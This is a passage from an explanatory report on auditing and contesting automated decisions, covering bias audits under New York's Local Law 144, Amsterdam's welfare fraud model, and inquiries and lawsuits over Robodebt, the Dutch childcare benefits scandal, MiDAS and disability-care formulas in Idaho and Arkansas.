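| Would repay, but the lender refuses them | 80 (10%) | 160 (20%) |
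| Would not repay, and the lender refuses them | 150 | 150 |
| Refusal letters | 230 | 310 |
| Letters that give a true reason | 230 | 310 |
| Approval rate | 77% | 69% |

The lender wrongly refuses people in group B twice as often as people in group A, but someone who checked all 540 letters against the model would find nothing wrong with the letters. Comparing approval rates would not reveal the problem either, because group B's rate is 90% of group A's, which satisfies the 80% rule. A US lender in this position would no longer break the federal credit Act unless it intended the difference, but a state regulator might still object.

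To find problems with automated decisions, an auditor has to count errors. This is difficult in lending because nobody observes whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The lender could approve a small random sample of applicants it would normally refuse and see how many repay. Errors are easier to count when a model selects people for investigation, because the investigators can report whether they found anything.

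### What outsiders need to see

Auditors can work with several kinds of access, and each answers different questions about a lender like Earnest:

| Access | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only: the auditor submits test applications | Whether changing an applicant's college changes the decision | How often the lender is wrong about real applicants |
| Documents | Why the lender says it chose the college variable, and whether it recorded any tests of its effects | Whether the system behaves as the documents describe |
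| Data on past decisions | Approval rates by group, and error rates if the outcomes are available | Which part of the process causes a difference |
| The full model | How the college variable affects each score | Why people chose it, and what staff did with the scores |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need, at the very least, access to a system's outputs, because running the system provides concrete evidence of how it behaves. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that access to outputs alone is not enough for a rigorous audit. Access to a model's internal workings lets auditors search for failures more effectively, and information about its development helps them decide what to test.

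Any test of outputs also depends on the lender's internal records, because the auditor has to run the same version with the same settings.

### New York's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 relies on group statistics instead of individual explanations. Since July 2023, an employer that uses certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test them every year for bias by race and sex. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tools. The main statistic is the *impact ratio*, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. The law sets no minimum ratio, although other discrimination laws still apply.

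For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acted as job seekers and looked for audit reports and notices on the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use identical software and have different obligations, and each judges for itself whether the law applies. The researchers call the result "null compliance" because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether there should have been one.

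Employers also have a reason not to publish. The maximum penalty of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year, and a discrimination suit based on a published audit could cost much more.

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for published audits, partly because the city keeps no central collection. They found 116, in 44 reports. Just over half (53%) contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. The earlier study found that nearly all ratios were above 0.8, but both findings can be true because an audit contains many ratios.

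The audits were often poor evidence about the employer that published them. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers, so an employer can publish an audit that contains little or none of its own data. Some auditors used test data instead, including randomly generated scores. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. To show how much this matters, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the range of possible selection rates for a group $a$:

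$$\frac{a_{sel}}{a_{app}+x}\le SR_a\le\frac{a_{sel}+x}{a_{app}+x}$$

Here $a_{app}$ is the number of applicants known to belong to the group, $a_{sel}$ is the number of them the tool selected, and $x$ is the number of applicants whose group is unknown. Suppose a tool selects 50% of white applicants and 45 of the 100 applicants known to be Black, which gives an impact ratio of 0.9. Another 50 applicants did not state their race. If all 50 were Black and the tool rejected them all, the true selection rate for Black applicants would be 45 out of 150, or 30%, and the ratio would be 0.6. If it selected them all, the ratio would be about 1.27.

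On this assumption, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants were distributed across groups in the same way as the other applicants, the figure was 28%. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even though it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants.

### Who checks the audits?

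The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. Its commissioner at the time told the city council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the task, and had not had many complaints (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, and 75% never reached the department. The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. When the Comptroller's staff examined the same companies, they found at least 17 potential violations.

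Timko and Schmidt give more detail in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a blog post from DCI Consulting, which sells these bias audits. The hotline told one test caller to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law. In its reply to the review, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread violations. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to research why so few people complain or to create a process for finding violations without complaints.

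The department's reply is weak because the 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers that *had* published audits, so the review could not show how many employers failed to publish a required one. A low number of complaints is not reassuring either, since a candidate who does not know that software scored her would not know to complain.

Enforcement may improve. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to companies, describes a new commissioner with a larger budget, a new data analysis division and an interest in algorithmic decisions.

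Connecticut's law on hiring tools, which takes effect in October 2027, is weaker. It requires employers to notify candidates but does not require bias audits. Earlier versions of the bill would also have made employers state the core reasons for an adverse decision, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). The final version does not entitle rejected candidates to group statistics or to the reasons for their own rejection.

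### Amsterdam's interpretable fraud model

Amsterdam tried to combine an explainable model with tests of its results. The model, called Smart Check, screened welfare applications and flagged the ones the city should investigate. Investigators could demand bank statements and visit people's homes, so a wrong flag could distress even applicants who eventually received their benefits.

The city used an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets people see how each input affects the score. It had 15 inputs, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, and the designers left out gender, nationality and age. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an investigation by a group of journalists, compares several ways of measuring the original model's bias:

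| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated Dutch applicants worse by the last measure and non-Dutch applicants worse by the others. The city chose to equalise wrongful flags as a share of all applicants, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

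No adjustment could make every measure equal. Let $p$ be the share of a group's applications that need investigating, $T$ the share of those that the model flags, and $D$ the share of its flags that are wrong. The share of people who did not need investigating but whom the model flags anyway is then

$$F=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{D}{1-D}\cdot T$$

If $D$ and $T$ are the same for two groups but $p$ differs, $F$ must differ too, unless the model never flags anyone wrongly or never flags anyone correctly. The figures in the table imply that $p$ was about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch ones. But $p$ depends on the investigators' labels, which the city admitted were partly subjective. If the investigators were too quick to find fault with non-Dutch applicants, some wrongful flags would have counted as correct, and the test would have understated the bias.

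The model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. To correct this, the developers changed the weight of past applications in training. Among applications that had needed investigating, they gave more weight to those from people with a Western nationality and less to the others. They did the reverse among applications that had not needed investigating. The difference almost disappeared in tests.

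In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 new applications. The bias reappeared in the opposite direction, with the model wrongly flagging Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. The model also led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating. The pilot was small, so some of the differences between groups may have been due to chance. But the project manager said the city could not "definitely" say that the model did not discriminate, and the city stopped the pilot in November 2023, as Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports.

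### What the explanations and the tests contributed

Because the model was interpretable, outsiders could discuss its design, and journalists could work out how it would score an invented applicant. The Participation Council, a committee that includes benefit recipients and their advocates, persuaded the city to use fewer inputs and to drop age, though the council needed only a list of the inputs to do this.

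But people could read how all 15 inputs affected the score and still not know that the model would wrongly flag women more often. The city could have accurately explained every flagged applicant's score, as the lender does in the invented example, without revealing this bias. It found the bias by comparing results across groups, and learned only from the pilot that the correction had failed on new applicants.

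Examining a model's inputs may still expose some harms before anyone uses the model. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that people could have identified the biases of a similar model in Rotterdam by studying its categories in light of Dutch welfare history. That is a good reason to give outsiders the documents early. In Amsterdam, however, developers and advisers examined the inputs and removed suspicious ones, and the model was still biased.

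The tests of results also missed some disparities, because the city had to choose which groups to compare. Lighthouse Reports found that the model also wrongly flagged parents more often, which the city had not checked, and that the correction for nationality had widened this gap. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that equal averages for migrants as a whole could hide discrimination against migrant women, or against those in certain postcodes.

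The tests also could not settle whether the city should score welfare applicants at all. The Participation Council wanted the city to abandon the project before the pilot, arguing that an algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. But the city's own analysis had found that its caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, and the city went back to relying on caseworkers when it stopped the pilot. A regulator who compares a model with perfection, rather than with the process it would replace, can protect a biased process that nobody has tested as thoroughly.

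The journalists had unusually good access, including the code and several versions of the model. Data protection law prevented the city from giving them individual records, so they designed tests, and the city ran them and sent back totals. This protected applicants' privacy, but the journalists had to trust the city's figures, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own results. Lighthouse Reports nevertheless suggests the arrangement as a template for auditing other public systems.

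### Registers that depend on the organisation

Most people affected by a public system will never receive its code, but they can at least learn from a public register that the system exists. Amsterdam submitted Smart Check to the Dutch government's national register before the pilot. The Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, lists the types of data the model used and the impact assessments the city carried out, and describes how staff would check each flag.

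The entry now states that the system is out of use, but not why. The city last changed the entry in September 2025, almost two years after stopping the pilot. It still states that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that it is better than staff at choosing applications to investigate. Anyone who relied on the entry would be correctly informed about the model's inputs but misled about its performance. The journalists learned about the failure from results they obtained from the city, and the Participation Council objected after city employees had presented the plan to it in person.

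A duty to register systems would not by itself keep such entries accurate. The Dutch government has announced that it will make registration mandatory, according to OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories*. New York City already publishes an annual list of the algorithmic tools its agencies use. According to City & State (2026), the State Comptroller criticised the city in 2026 for relying on agencies to report their own tools, and the city replied that its latest list contained a record number. That could reflect better reporting, wider use, or both.

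In the UK, public bodies can publish details of their systems under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. In *AI and automation*, written for the legal charity Public Law Project, Leslie (2024) calls for a legal duty to do so. Lawyers and campaigners told the charity that their clients struggled to find out what part automation played in decisions about them, and that authorities often refused requests for information, saying disclosure could harm law enforcement. Leslie expects published records to help people bring challenges, but describes no case where one did.

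Leslie also points out that authorities often resolve a client's problem before the case reaches court. The system that may have treated her unlawfully then keeps making decisions about other people.

### The single wrong decision

Good statistics on a system may also do nothing to help an individual it has treated wrongly. Suppose the lender in the invented example improves its model so that it wrongly refuses 80 people in each group. An auditor who compares the groups will find no difference, but 160 people who would repay still do not get a loan. If the lender refused one of them because it recorded her income incorrectly, the auditor's statistics will not reveal the error.

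*Pramana* (2026), which proposes a way to record and check the claims that AI systems make, raises a similar point about hiring. To contest a rejection, a candidate needs to know what the system claimed about her and the evidence it used, and an impact ratio includes neither.

Audits also cover only the groups someone has decided to test. Local Law 144 does not require tests for age or disability, so its audits would not have helped Kyle Behm show that his bipolar disorder had counted against him in personality tests. An explanation can give someone like him a reason to complain, and complaints can lead a regulator to problems it would not have thought to test for. The 2026 fine against Uber, for example, began with a complaint from drivers.

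Regulators could also use individual explanations as data. If the lender had to report its reasons for refusal by group, a regulator could see that short credit histories accounted for most of the additional refusals in group B, and ask the lender to justify that criterion. The regulator would first have to check a sample of the refusal letters against the model, because a similar tally of the reasons Earnest gave could have pointed to income instead of college default rates.

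## Inquiries and lawsuits after large-scale harm

Regulators failed to prevent some of the worst harm that governments have done with automated decisions. Australia's Robodebt scheme and Michigan's MiDAS system falsely accused benefit recipients of owing money. The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters, and Idaho and Arkansas used formulas to cut disabled people's care. Inquiries and lawsuits later uncovered how these systems worked, what officials had told people and, in some cases, what the officials had known.

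### How Robodebt created false debts

Australian welfare benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. From July 2015 to November 2019, the Department of Human Services looked for people who had under-reported their earnings by comparing their reports with tax records, which often gave only a total for the year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people involved in the scheme, describes the process:

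1. The department took a person's annual income from the tax records.
2. It divided this income evenly among the fortnights of the year.
3. It compared the average with what she had reported for each fortnight on benefits.
4. If the average was higher, it invited her to prove that she had reported correctly.
5. If she did not, it demanded that she repay part of her benefits.

Suppose a woman earns 26,000 Australian dollars in the first half of the year and nothing in the second half, when she claims benefits. Under a simplified income test, the full benefit is $600 a fortnight. She can earn $150 a fortnight without losing any of it, and each further dollar reduces it by 50 cents.

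| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights with work | 13 fortnights without work |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned | $2,000 | $0 |
| Benefit she received, correctly | $0 | $600 |
| Income after averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit that the average implies | $175 | $175 |
| Supposed overpayment | None | $425 |

Her false debt for the year is

$$13\times 0.5\times\left(\frac{26{,}000}{26}-150\right)=5{,}525$$

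A 10% penalty, which the department often added, would bring the claimed debt to $6,077.50. She owes nothing, because she reported her income correctly every fortnight. If the department had applied its average consistently, it would also have owed her $175 for each fortnight she worked, but it looked only for overpayments.

Averaging works for people with a steady salary, which few benefit recipients have. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor who analysed the method for the official inquiry, pointed out on the tax policy blog Austaxpolicy that it is particularly unsuitable for students because the academic and tax years do not coincide. He had warned about averaging in 2017 and thought at the time that "they can't possibly have done that", according to the ANU Reporter's *income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*.

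### A simple method and a hidden legal problem

A department could explain this method in two sentences, so technical opacity was not the main obstacle to stopping it. But officials did not explain it to the people affected. The debt notices did not show how the department had calculated the debts, according to the overview of the inquiry's final report, reproduced in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The first letters asked people to confirm their annual income online, without warning them that the department would then spread it evenly over the period. Someone who confirmed a correct figure could therefore end up with a false debt. Officials also left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to force people to respond online.

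Recipients had to disprove debts going back up to five years, although the department had told them on its website to keep payslips for only six months. Staff had previously checked about 20,000 cases a year by hand and asked employers for details when necessary. From September 2016, the department sent 20,000 letters a week.

By January 2017, newspapers were widely reporting false debts and critics had publicly explained what was wrong with averaging, but the scheme continued for almost three more years. Vredenburgh argued that people could correct their debts once campaigners had publicised the method. People who still had their payslips could do so, but the department kept sending the same demand to others.

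Publicity did not reveal that the government had received legal advice against the method. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The 2015 Cabinet proposal did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way officials assessed income would not change. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, asked about the legal advice in 2017, senior officials handed it over but falsely said that the Department of Human Services had since changed the process to meet the lawyers' concerns. The Ombudsman accepted that the system followed the law, and ministers cited the Ombudsman's report against their critics.

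In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, Justice Murphy (2021) noted that a tribunal had rejected averaging in about 29 cases by the end of May 2017. The department corrected those debts but kept using averaging, which was easier because the tribunal did not publish such decisions. In 2018 an outside law firm advised in a draft that averaging was unlawful, but the department never asked it to finalise the advice. The government changed course only in late 2019, after two recipients had gone to the Federal Court and the Solicitor-General had advised that an average alone could not prove a debt.

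### Who answered for Robodebt

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), an official inquiry with the power to compel evidence, obtained more than 958,000 documents from the government and heard 115 witnesses. The commission blamed ministers, senior officials and ineffective oversight bodies, and found dishonesty and collusion to conceal that the scheme had no legal basis. It referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission.

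In March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Mark Withnell, a manager at the Department of Human Services, had intentionally misled officials at the Department of Social Services in 2015 while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and that Serena Wilson, a senior official at the Department of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The Commission found that the other four had not engaged in corrupt conduct. They included Scott Morrison, later prime minister, who had authorised officials to develop the proposal when he was social services minister.

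The commission referred nobody for prosecution, because key admissions from its investigation are inadmissible in a criminal trial and the other evidence was insufficient. The power to compel answers therefore helped establish who was responsible but did not lead to criminal punishment.

### What the documents were worth

The government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them. In 2020 it announced that it would refund this money and cancel the remaining debts. It also agreed to pay $112 million to settle a class action, mainly to compensate people for the time it had held their money. Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* states that 54% of those who received a share got less than $300, and one in four got less than $50.

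When Murphy approved that settlement in 2021, he saw little evidence that ministers or officials had known the scheme was unlawful. He recalled the saying that a "stuff-up" is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy. The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants had never seen. Their lawyers used them to allege misfeasance in public office. They had to show that officials knew they were acting unlawfully, or were recklessly indifferent to whether they were, and that officials also knew of or disregarded the likely harm.

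In June 2026, Justice Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, set aside the earlier settlement and approved a new one. The new settlement provides up to $548.5 million, including $475 million in compensation, on top of the original $112 million. The two sides settled before a trial, so no court has ruled that an official committed misfeasance. But the new evidence greatly strengthened the claim, and none of it concerned how the system calculated debts. Even a perfect explanation of a person's debt would not have shown what officials knew about the law.

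People who lost money can choose a fixed payment of $1,750 without proving further harm. Most others with an averaged debt can get $1,000 if they show the debt harmed them. Anyone with larger losses can ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to $50,000 for a psychiatric illness. The settlement also covers people who developed such an illness after someone close to them died, if a Robodebt contributed to the death.

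About 125,000 people registered for the new compensation, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). That is far fewer than the 433,000 who had received unlawful demands. The government used its own records to pay the 2020 refunds, whereas people had to register to claim the new compensation (Federal Court of Australia, *Notice of Proposed Settlement*, 2025). Some people who did not register may have decided that a small payment was not worth reopening the matter, and others may not have seen the notice.

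Beach expected the administrator to make the fixed payments by February 2027 and the individually assessed ones by July 2028, 13 years after the scheme began. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* gave an earlier date, the end of 2026. In September 2026 parliament passed a bill to stop the payments from being taxed or reducing recipients' benefits (OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026)). The company that helped fund the litigation is still disputing the $35 million Beach awarded it. Caulfield (2026) reported its appeal in August in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*.

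### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority paid childcare benefits in advance and checked later whether parents qualified. From 2013 it used a model to score applications for the risk of errors, and staff reviewed those with the highest scores. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the reviewers did not know why the model had given an application a high score. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021 for its unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data.

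The model was only one of the ways parents came under investigation. Fraud teams also investigated parents as a group because they used a particular childcare agency. If officials found a missing document or an unpaid part of the childcare bill, they often reclaimed the entire benefit for the year, which could amount to tens of thousands of euros. Many parents could not find out what they had done wrong. Some who asked for their files received pages that officials had almost completely blacked out.

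A lawyer for some of the parents, two members of parliament and journalists from *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws gradually uncovered what had happened. In 2017, an internal legal adviser had recommended compensating a group of parents, but her superiors did not act on the advice, which became public only in 2020. That December, a parliamentary inquiry published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), which blamed the tax authority, ministers, parliament and the administrative courts. The government resigned in January 2021, and prosecutors decided that month not to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority.

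The state promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim, and more to those with larger losses. By 2025 it had recognised roughly 40,000 parents, but many were still waiting for a decision on their full losses. A flat payment is quick because officials do not have to reconstruct each case. Working out what a family lost when it fell into debt or had to sell its home takes much longer, especially if the original records are poor.

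### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS in October 2013. The system searched for discrepancies between claimants' and employers' reports, and until August 2015 it could issue fraud findings without human review. Like Robodebt, it sometimes averaged income, spreading a worker's quarterly wages evenly over the weeks of the quarter, so someone who had lost her job halfway through could appear to have claimed benefits while still earning.

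The agency then sent her a questionnaire, often to an online account she no longer used, asking whether she had intentionally given false information. If she did not reply within about ten days, the system could treat her silence as evidence of fraud. The notices did not properly explain the basis of the accusation. The agency demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of up to four times that amount, and could take the money from her wages and tax refunds.

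Legal clinics noticed the pattern when people facing similar accusations came to them for help, and a federal lawsuit followed in 2015. The agency later reviewed 22,427 automated fraud findings and reversed 93% of them. That figure is the actual error rate for the findings it reviewed, not a reversal rate among people who chose to appeal.

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency refunded about $21 million. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held that people could seek damages from the state for violating their right to due process. The state then agreed to pay another $20 million, and a court approved the settlement in 2024. The settlement did not determine which officials or contractors were at fault.

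### Disclosure in Idaho and Arkansas

The two American disability-care cases are the best evidence that disclosing a method can help people win. In 2011 Idaho changed the formula it used to set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities, and some budgets fell by as much as 30%. The state's notices did not explain the cuts. When the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Idaho asked for the formula, the state called it a trade secret.

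The ACLU sued in 2012, in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, and a judge ordered Idaho to disclose the formula it used to set people's budgets, which turned out to be a spreadsheet. Experts found that the developers had discarded about two thirds of the historical records because of errors or gaps, so the remaining data might not represent the people whose budgets depended on it. In 2016 the federal court ruled that the state's method and its appeal process violated due process. A settlement for about 4,000 people, approved in 2017, required Idaho to develop a new method and protected their budgets in the meantime.

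Nurses in Arkansas had used their judgement to decide how many hours of home care disabled people received. From January 2016, they instead entered each person's answers to a long questionnaire into software, which assigned the person to one of 23 groups, each with a fixed number of hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and needs help to get out of bed, had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32. The nurse who assessed her could not explain the result.

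Legal Aid of Arkansas, which represented Dobbs and others, obtained the rules through litigation. While giving evidence, one of the algorithm's designers worked through a case by hand and found that the state's software was applying the rules incorrectly. The software had also mishandled cerebral palsy, reducing the hours of many people with the condition. An explanation of a single decision could reveal this sort of error if it gave an expert enough detail to repeat the calculation.

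A state court struck down the Arkansas method in 2018 because the state had not properly notified the public before adopting it, not because of the coding errors. Disclosure of the errors did strengthen the public case against the system. In 2022 a federal appeals court also allowed some recipients to seek damages from individual officials over inadequate notices. Damages matter because restoring a person's care hours does not compensate her for months without enough help to eat or use the toilet.

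In both states, recipients had lawyers who could demand documents, experts who could test the methods, and courts that could order changes. If Idaho had voluntarily sent its spreadsheet to 4,000 people, few of them would have noticed the missing data.

### What delayed redress

| Obstacle | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | MiDAS | Idaho and Arkansas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing reasons | Debt notices did not show the calculation | Many parents did not learn what they had done wrong | Notices did not properly explain the accusation | Idaho kept its formula secret; an Arkansas nurse could not explain a cut |
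| Reversed burden of proof | People had to disprove debts up to five years old | Parents had to document all their costs | The system could treat silence as fraud | People had to challenge formulas they could not see |
| Ignored legal advice | Officials disregarded advice from 2014 and 2018 | Managers did not act on advice from 2017 | No known example | No known example |
| Lack of representation | The class action depended on a law firm willing to risk its own money | Many parents had no lawyer | Many people faced fraud accusations alone | Most people could not have obtained the rules without free lawyers |
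| Weak oversight | Officials misled the Ombudsman, and the tribunal did not publish its rulings | The highest administrative court accepted full repayment until 2019 | No human checked many fraud findings | Neither state found the faults before people sued |

The obstacles reinforced each other. An Australian who did not know how the department had calculated her debt was less likely to look for a lawyer, and without one she was unlikely to find out that the tribunal had already rejected the same calculation for someone else. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes how the scheme continued despite numerous tribunal rulings and several official inquiries.

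The faults stayed hidden more because of secrecy than because the systems were complex. Robodebt's calculation relied on division, Idaho used a spreadsheet, and an expert could check the Arkansas calculation by hand. The Dutch risk model may have been harder to understand, but the rule that parents had to repay everything was simple.

### Would better explanations have prevented the harm?

Better explanations would probably have prevented some false debts in Australia. The first letter could have said, "If you confirm this total, we will assume you earned $1,000 in every fortnight, including those when you had no work." Many people would then have objected instead of confirming the figure. The potential benefit was large, since 99,404 people, or 76% of those whose cases went through the online system by late January 2017, had debts based on averaging.

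Only about 40% of recipients in the 2015 trials contacted the department. Some had moved, and others no longer checked their government accounts. No wording could have helped people who never saw the letter, and some who did see it could not get old payslips because their employers had closed. Both groups needed the department to prove its claim before demanding money.

In the Netherlands, a clear explanation would have helped parents who could find a missing document. If a letter had correctly told a mother that she owed €10,000 because she had not paid €200 of her childcare bill, she would have understood the decision. But she would still have had little chance of overturning it before October 2019, when the highest administrative court abandoned its strict interpretation of the law. Her objection would have been to the rule itself, as with Earnest's green card requirement.

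Michigan's claimants would have benefited more from specific reasons. A worker who learned that the agency had spread her wages over weeks when she was unemployed could have sent proof of her last day at work. A specific reason would not have helped someone who never opened the online questionnaire, but a human check before each fraud finding might have protected both.

Being honest with the people who had the power to stop Robodebt might have prevented far more harm than sending better letters to welfare recipients. If the Cabinet proposal had disclosed the use of income averaging and the need to change the law, ministers would have had to abandon the idea, defend it in parliament or knowingly proceed without legal authority. If officials had answered the Ombudsman truthfully in 2017, he would have had strong grounds to conclude that the scheme was unlawful. Neither disclosure required a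 new explanation technique, because officials already had the relevant advice, which some of them hid.

The Royal Commission directly asked for clearer explanations to the public in only two of its 57 recommendations. In one of those, it also asked for a clear way to seek review, and for business rules and algorithms that independent experts can examine. Its other recommendations included attaching legal advice to Cabinet proposals, obliging departments to help the Ombudsman, publishing important tribunal decisions and creating a body to audit automated decisions. The government accepted 56 of the recommendations in full or in principle, according to Services Australia, the agency that now administers benefits.

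### Failures that came to light

These cases are well documented because the systems failed badly and people found out, so they cannot show how often automated decisions cause such harm. Amsterdam abandoned its welfare fraud model after a pilot, and no royal commission followed. A system that wrongly refuses a few people each month may never lead to a lawsuit.

The selection of cases may also make explanations look less useful than they are. If a clear letter lets someone spot a mistake and a clerk corrects it the same day, no inquiry will examine the case. But people who receive a convincing false reason may never complain, so their cases will be missing too. All the systems were also run by governments, which have to answer to parliaments and public inquiries. A private lender like Earnest can settle a case with much less disclosure.

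Robodebt's records could provide a better test. The scheme went through several versions, and the government later identified which debts relied on averaging. Researchers could compare how many recipients of each letter replied, avoided a false debt or appealed. Staffing and procedures also changed between versions, so the fairest comparison would be between people with similar work histories who received different letters at about the same time.
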